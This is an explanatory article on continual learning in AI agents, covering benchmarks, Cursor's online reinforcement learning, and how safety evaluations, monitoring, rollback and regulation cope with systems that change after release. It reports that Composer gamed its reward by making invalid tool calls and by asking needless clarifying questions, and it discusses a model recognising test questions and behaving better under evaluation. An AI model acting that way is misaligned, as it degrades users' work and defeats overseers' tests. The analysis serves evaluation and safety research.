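| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 62.8 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | −7.6 | 3.6 | 15.2 |

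The two sources differ most on Opus 4.7 and the notepad systems. Their results for the radio scans are identical, so the differences must come from other tasks or from how the scores are combined.

Gain can be misleading without reward, because a system can improve a lot and still perform poorly. On the medical studies, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. Experience improved its estimates from very poor to poor.

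### Did full history really beat the memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both earned their highest average rewards with full history. With the same model, ACE cost more than three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much.

The evidence against Mem0 is much weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history had nearly the same gain and cost in the paper, and Mem0 had the larger gain on the leaderboard. Mem0's reward was lower in both sources, but the paper's 95% intervals overlap widely (15.1 ± 6.4 for Mem0 and 20.1 ± 9.1 for full history). Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a notepad than with its full history.

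Results on individual tasks are also more mixed. If we divide the paper's per-task gains by each system's room for improvement, full history ranks first only on the radio scans, with 38%. Mem0 led on bug fixes (27%), the notepad on medical studies (16%) and sales (75%), and Claude Code on the database (44%) and poker (7%). Full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the best average because it gained something on every task. The same model with a notepad earned 64% less at poker than it did with no experience. Sales forecasting accounted for almost half of the winning system's average gain, so a different choice of tasks could change the ranking.

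Full history probably helps because it keeps the original evidence. A memory system has to select what to save before it is clear what later problems will require. If an agent notes only that prices are in cents, it can't check which product group that came from, whereas a full record still contains the query and its result.

In the talk, Asawa suggested another reason, which he described as intuition. An agent may be overconfident in a memory it has written and slow to revise it, and extra processing can fill the context with unrelated material. Experimenters could test these explanations by giving the agent expert-written notes. If it still did badly, the problem would be how it uses notes, not how it writes them.

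The sequences were also short enough to suit keeping the full history. Asawa (2026) accepts in the write-up of another talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*, that tasks of this length may not expose the limits of that approach. The opposite approach has already worked better on a longer task, a card game with hundreds of decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes a system in which the agent never sees its chat log and instead receives a fixed set of organised information at each decision.

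### Stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons, so Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. They divide each task into stretches with constant conditions, such as one poker opponent or one software project. Stability is the gain on the first problem of each stretch, when the system has only experience from earlier stretches to rely on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems. Each part is weighted by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the normalised gain.

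Suppose a task has two stretches of five problems, a maximum reward of 1 and a stateless reward of 0.2 throughout. With experience, a system earns 0.2 on the very first problem, 0.1 on the first problem after the change and 0.6 on the other eight. Then

stability = 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.20) / 0.8 = −0.0125,

plasticity = 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.40,

and the normalised gain is 0.3875. The system learns well within each stretch, but its old knowledge misleads it briefly when conditions change.

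In the benchmark, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

These figures rest on few problems. In poker, only five of the 120 hands count towards stability, and the first of those comes before the agent has any experience. Stability is also closer to forward transfer than to retention, because it tests whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, not whether the system can still do the old problems. Plasticity includes any benefit from older knowledge after the first problem of a stretch.

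### Typical errors

Some agents overreact to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and concluded that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York. It cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. When its next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. A forecast between the two would have made better use of both results. The score is also a poor guide to any one product, because it covers 75 forecasts.

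Other agents fail to use what they have stored. By its fifteenth medical study, one agent had already seen studies that measured family history, cognitive test scores and a blood protein. The new study lacked these variables, so the agent needed its earlier evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it decided that the definitions of those groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. Its reward was 0.005, compared with an average of 0.162 for perfect predictions.

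Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, and it counts as one in their calculation because the study was the third in its stretch. But the agent failed to reuse old knowledge, which most researchers would call a problem of stability.

In the database task, a third common error was to settle on a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback that the agent's answers were wrong.

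### Limits of the benchmark

The sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in months of work. None of the tested systems changes its weights, so the results can't be used to judge whether training would do better than notes. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November.

Even a perfect learner would score below 100% on normalised gain, by an unknown amount, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that a system learned a quarter of what it could have. The maximum for the database task assumes that every question is answered correctly without a query, although most answers have to come from the data. In the radio task, the scoring counts all the channels from the beginning, although five channels dominate the first 30 scans. Human scores would help show how much of the maximum is achievable,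 and Asawa and colleagues say that work on a human baseline is under way for some tasks.

The error margins are probably also too narrow, because the experimenters ran most stateful systems five times but each stateless baseline only once. GPT-5.4's stateless winnings at poker ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds depending on the system around it, and its gains varied by less than that. Small gains at poker are therefore weak evidence of learning.

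### Results with Claude Fable 5

Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, says Anthropic used it at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to show that the model outperformed systems based on Opus or Sonnet. The available details are second-hand. BestHub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* describes a trial on the database task in which the models could save files between questions, and Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the same findings to an Anthropic engineer.

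Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded its failures and unconfirmed guesses and rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 marked what it was unsure about but verified only 7–33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated its errors, verified up to 73% of its answers, and turned the results into rules it used later.

These percentages describe how carefully the models kept notes, not how much they gained. They compare Fable 5's best runs with Opus's full range. BestHub's total is 30 items, but the benchmark has 40 questions, so the trial probably differed from the standard one.

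Anthropic published a more direct comparison on a different task, the card game Slay the Spire. Access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models make better use of notes than the ones on the leaderboard, but the result comes from a single game and does not show whether notes would now beat full history.

### What other benchmarks count as learning

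Asawa and colleagues abbreviate Continual Learning Bench to CL-Bench, which is easy to confuse with CL-bench, an unrelated test. CL-bench tests whether a model can apply new rules or facts supplied in its context, while Continual Learning Bench measures how well a system learns from its own earlier attempts.

LifelongAgentBench (2025) tests agents on databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, using tasks built from named skills such as particular SQL commands. An agent has learned if experience with a skill helps it on later tasks that need the same skill. In its experiments, putting past attempts back into the context had limited benefit, because much of the material was irrelevant and the context filled up. Keeping the full history in context did better in Continual Learning Bench, perhaps because its models are newer and have larger context windows. Asawa and colleagues object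 that benchmarks of this kind specify in advance what the agent should learn. A capable model may also already know the SQL commands and have little to gain from experience.

SWE-Bench-CL (2025) arranges software issues in chronological order, scores each as solved or unsolved, and applies the older measures of forgetting and transfer to coding agents. Asawa and colleagues consider it the closest benchmark to their own, but say that its score is saturated and that nobody has evaluated frontier systems on it. Their bug-fixing task avoids saturation by giving more credit for fixes that take fewer steps. A fix in 21 steps earns 0.50 and a fix in 11 earns 0.75, so learning is still measurable even if the agent solves every issue.

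MemoryBench (2025) tests whether a system's answers improve after feedback from simulated users. It found that existing memory systems were neither effective nor efficient enough. Asawa and colleagues group MemoryBench with tests of recall over long conversations, but learning from feedback is closer to what their own benchmark measures.

AgentCL (2026) controls how the tasks in a stream are related, so an agent's gain from related tasks can be compared with its gain from unrelated ones. If unrelated tasks help as much as related ones, the agent has probably learned something general about the test and little about the subject. Gain on a single sequence cannot reveal this because it counts every benefit of experience, including familiarity with the answer format.

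*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger benchmark with newer models, but it still lacks the comparison needed to measure gain. It contains 120 professional tasks, such as maintaining a chip design, with five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and it keeps its memories and skills throughout. The best of 17 configurations, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels when it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. It passed the first level in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%.

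These results do not establish whether the agents learned. That decline could arise because an agent must pass every level to complete a task. Even with a constant 70% chance of passing each level, an agent that learned nothing would complete all five in only 17% of tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised a configuration's completion rate by a median of 5.3 points, but a second attempt can help even an agent that will remember nothing afterwards.

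*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge carried between tasks would require a matched run in which the agent is reset between tasks. Its design would also allow a similar test within a task. Evaluators can start one agent at level four with all the files it needs from earlier levels, then compare it with another that worked through levels one to three itself. If both had equally good files, any advantage of the second agent would come from its experience.

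## Systems that keep learning in use

A deployed system that keeps learning changes while people are using it. Its operator has to choose which experience it learns from and check what it has learned before customers rely on the result. The developers of the code editor Cursor have described how they do this with two of their models, and what went wrong.

### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they turned users' responses into training data.

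Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the system also has to know when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a separate small model that scored each suggestion from 11 inputs, such as the programming language, and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted the main model to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place, so they trained it by reinforcement learning. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

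0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets a higher reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward used in practice also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The update follows the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses a. The average E must be taken over actions that the current model took. After an update, the stored responses belong to the previous version, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh responses before the next update. One round takes one and a half to two hours.

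The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate had been 25%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 28%.

### Composer

Composer is a larger Cursor model that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, and they therefore train on real use as well. Each cycle works as follows:

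1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The developers run the candidate on a set of tests, including their own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they release the candidate.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in one day. The developers compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions during the same period.

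| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code itself got better. They also don't show whether the model lost any older abilities, which only the tests in step 4 of this loop could reveal.

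Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without helping users. One was to exploit the developers' practice of discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

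The second problem was that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, and the model received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward did not limit how often the model asked them, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. The developers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

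Both problems arise because training favors an option with zero reward whenever the alternatives have a negative expected reward. Cursor Tab relies on the same effect to learn when to show no suggestion, as its developers intended. In Composer, the zero-reward option was a broken call or an unnecessary question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, and that each one amounts to a bug report. This holds only if the reward reflects what users want. In both cases it did not, and engineers had to repair it by hand. People also choose which interactions count, write the tests and decide how large a regression has to be to stop a release. The standard that the model learns to meet changes only when someone rewrites it, even though the weights are updated several times a day.

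The A/B results apply only to Composer 1.5, and Composer has since moved on to later versions. outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) records disrupted service for Composer 2.5 on 5 November 2026, so that version was still in use then. The models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists only Grok, a model family xAI launched. Neither page shows whether the five-hour cycle continues.

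### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Predictive maintenance in factories is a more traditional continual-learning problem. A model uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine will need attention. When a manufacturer introduces a new product configuration, the readings change, but the model must keep working for the configurations still in production. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies this domain-incremental problem with Bosch data covering 25 configurations over five years. The machines produce too much data for the company to store it all and retrain repeatedly.

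The study combines continual learning with robust optimisation, which chooses actions that still work acceptably if the predictions are somewhat wrong. It compares this approach with fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and training a separate model for each configuration. The continual methods predicted better than these baselines, and indicators related to maintenance costs were more than 40% lower.

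The separate models are the most informative comparison because they avoid forgetting, so less forgetting cannot explain an advantage over them. Shared experience is a likely source, since a new configuration starts with little data of its own. Robust optimisation may also account for part of the saving if the baselines did not use it.

The experiments use recorded data, so the 40% is an estimate of what the methods would have saved. In live use, the model's advice would affect the data it later learns from. If it recommends servicing a machine early, nobody finds out whether the machine would have failed. A trial that assigned some machines to the new system and others to the old one would measure the saving directly.

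### Why a test at release goes out of date

Bosch can check a maintenance model's predictions against later failures, but it is harder to check whether a general-purpose assistant has become less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to its refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

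The general argument has three premises:

1. A test describes the version that the testers examined.
2. Later updates change how the system behaves.
3. Those changes depend on experience that the testers cannot foresee.

It follows that passing a test at release cannot guarantee how the system will behave months later.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. Ten fine-tuning examples were enough to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests, and training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions supports the third premise, since its developers learned of it only after it had developed. However, the argument concerns tests at release,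 and operators can also test later versions, restrict what updates can change, and monitor the system in use.

### Testing every version

The most direct response to the first premise is to test each version before anyone uses it, as Cursor does. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for factories. Every week, a program checks whether performance has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data has accumulated. If so, it trains several candidates, tests them on past data and advances only the best. The models form a chain, and each can retrain only after the model it depends on has passed its test.

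An average score can hide many changes in individual results. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, tested updates on scenarios outside the group each update was meant to teach. On average, an update to one planner changed the outcome in 26–29% of those scenarios, from success to failure or the reverse. The overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 points because most of the changes cancelled out. An improvement at one junction doesn't help a passenger whose usual junction has become dangerous, so testers should look at individual scenarios as well as the total.

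Operators also need to choose the right version for comparison. Backward transfer measures change from the score just after the planner learned a group, so it misses any earlier loss. In simulations where the planner's decisions determined the car's path, backward transfer was −0.007, which suggests almost no forgetting. But compared with the original model, the planner was already 0.130 worse on a group just after learning it, and 0.135 worse by the end. An operator who compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor can miss earlier losses in the same way at every update. If the rules allow a loss of 0.2 points per update, a hundred updates could lower the score by 20 points without one failed test. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early version as well would reveal the decline.

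Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful one will pass testing. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful and the tests catch 90% of those. An operator that releases a version every five hours would release a harmful one about every six weeks, while one that releases four versions a year would do so about once in 50 years. Each frequent update may do less damage, but operators that update often still need to detect harmful updates quickly after release.

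Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that a model given the same evaluations repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if its feedback is implicit and the tests become part of what it learns from. CodeBot might learn that formal, systematic questions usually come from testers, and be more careful with those than with ordinary users' questions. Keeping test sessions out of the training data reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because operators who keep releasing whichever candidate passes a fixed test also select for versions that suit the test. Hidden test questions that change over time would help.

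Chan suggests two checks that might be practical to run often. One is a classifier that examines a model's internal activity during use. It can perform about as well as a language model acting as judge, with a fraction of the computation. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws have changed. This is useful under drift because the tester does not need to know the new right answer, but it would miss a car that breaks the same law both day and night. Chan says that neither check has yet been applied to continual learning and that neither is likely to be sufficient.

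Testing every version becomes impractical when each user has a different one. Chan imagines half the world's adults having personal assistants that continually learn about their lives. Cursor avoids this problem as long as it trains a single Composer model for everyone, but its developers are exploring versions for particular organisations, each of which would need its own tests.

### Restricting what an update can change

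The second premise would matter less if updates could affect only a small, known part of a system's behaviour. The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and retesting it when it moves too far. It also suggests keeping safety behaviour in stable components, separate from the components that learn.

How well a limit on distance works depends on how distance is measured. In the reinforcement learning experiments, for example, the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. The average change can also be small even when the response to one rare but dangerous request changes completely. Using separate components protects the frozen weights more firmly, but the learning component can still change the whole system's answer.

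Storing memory as readable text makes updates easier to inspect. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about company databases and stores what it learns as definitions of business measures and reporting conventions. A judge decides which proposed entries the system may use. When the researchers switched the judge off, the store grew from 764 entries to 909, and accuracy on new questions fell from 36.3% to 19.9%.

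Even with the judge, new lessons interfered with old ones. After the system learned from 146 more questions, it answered 261 of the original 353 correctly, down from 269. Readable memory therefore does not prevent forgetting. A person can still find and delete a bad definition, but a store with thousands of entries may be too large for anyone to read in full.

### Monitoring and rollback

When operators cannot predict what a system will encounter, they can still monitor its results and return to an earlier version if those results are bad. Composer's developers noticed through monitoring that its rate of edits was falling, even though they had not predicted the cause.

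However, a monitor designed for the released version can go out of date along with its tests. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail, and compares a frozen one with one that keeps learning from the outcomes of earlier runs. In one typical case, the experimenters switched the robot to stacking blocks without warning. When failed runs from the next 30 were paired with successful ones, the learning monitor gave the failed run a higher risk score in 85.0% of pairs, compared with 75.5% for the frozen monitor. False alarms stayed near the 10% target. Across five sets of results, the learning monitor flagged 79–95% of failures shortly after a change, and the frozen one flagged 44–92%.

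At first, the learning monitor performed the same as the frozen one, and it improved only as outcomes arrived. Learning from outcomes works for a robot that visibly drops a block, but it would work less well for an assistant whose bad advice is discovered months later or never. A monitor that learns can also get worse, so its operator needs to check it against a fixed set of known failures.

Researchers at the Oxford initiative hope that interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, will provide earlier warnings. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check that those features were intact after every update. Current methods describe a fixed model, and none is mature enough to track its features through continual training.

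Rollback restores a system's earlier weights, but it cannot undo what the system has already done, such as deleting a customer's files. It also removes everything useful the system has learned since those weights were saved. If the world has changed, the restored version may be safe but out of date. A log of what the system learned in each update would help an operator roll back no further than necessary.

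### Evaluating the trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying in advance how a system might change, instead of only reacting afterwards. They describe a system by what carries over from one interaction to the next.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – |
| CL1, in-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes or another external store | Across sessions |
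| CL3, parameter-based | Weights or other parameters | Across sessions |

One system can combine several levels. Most chatbots learn at CL1, and those with memory learn at CL2. The scheme is broader than the Oxford initiative's definition, which requires the weights to change.

Let z(s, t) be everything the system carries with it after turn t of session s, including its weights, notes and conversation. Its answer to an input x comes from the distribution

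p(· | z(s, t), x).

In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. In the other systems the answers can depend on the system's history. Because z is too large to interpret directly, Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile b(s, t) of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests). The behavioural trajectory is the path this profile follows as the system gains experience. Two copies of the same assistant can start with identical profiles and develop very different ones because they served different people.

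Their proposed evaluation has two parts, a sandbox for use before release and a monitor for use afterwards. It would work like this:

1. Evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of sessions. The inputs come from scripts, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices.
2. The copies receive feedback and learn from it as they would in use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities.
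4. They use the recorded trajectories to train a monitor that forecasts a system's future profile from its present state and expected inputs.
5. After release, the monitor looks for systems that are heading towards dangerous behaviour or becoming hard to predict.

The sandbox shows how ordinary use can change the system and how much effort an attacker would need to cause worse changes. Pausing learning during the measurements addresses part of Chan's concern, because the system cannot learn from the test questions. It could still behave differently if it recognised that the whole sandbox was an evaluation.

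Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two ways the plan might fail. The first is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubles every ten sessions, a difference of 0.1% becomes 10% after about 66 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 33 sessions.

The second is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Sandbox runs might all settle into a harmless pattern while a dangerous one remains undiscovered. If 300 independent runs all end well, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar runs would end badly, but 1% of a million users is 10,000 people. The calculation assumes that real users behave like simulated ones, whereas an attacker would look for the cases that the sandbox missed.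 Cursor's developers trained on real users because they doubted that simulated ones would be accurate enough.

Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in practice. The paper argues for a programme of research and does not test a complete sandbox. It recommends starting with today's chatbots and agents, and designing future systems to be easier to predict. Developers could use update rules that make small differences shrink, limit how much experience a system accumulates between checks, and add circuit breakers that pause learning when forecasts become unreliable. Each of these measures would make the system less adaptable, so developers would have to decide how much adaptability to give up for predictability.

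### Rules for changes planned in advance

Regulators of medical devices already have a procedure for software that changes after approval. In the United States, manufacturers normally need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

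The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same ones.
- **Modification protocol.** How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and release the update.
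- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For software that finds lung nodules in scans, a plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the update if it still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a separate test set. Using the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

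The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later learning, and Article 72 requires them to monitor systems after sale.

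Most of the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules address the argument about release-time tests by having the regulator approve only a range of changes and a procedure for checking them. The manufacturer does not have to foresee every example the model will learn from, but it does have to know which kinds of change to expect and be able to measure whether they are acceptable. That is realistic for a nodule detector, which has one task and a clear test, but would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant that learns different things from each user. An ordinary coding assistant is neither a medical device nor one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so under these provisions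 Cursor can decide how thoroughly to test each new version.
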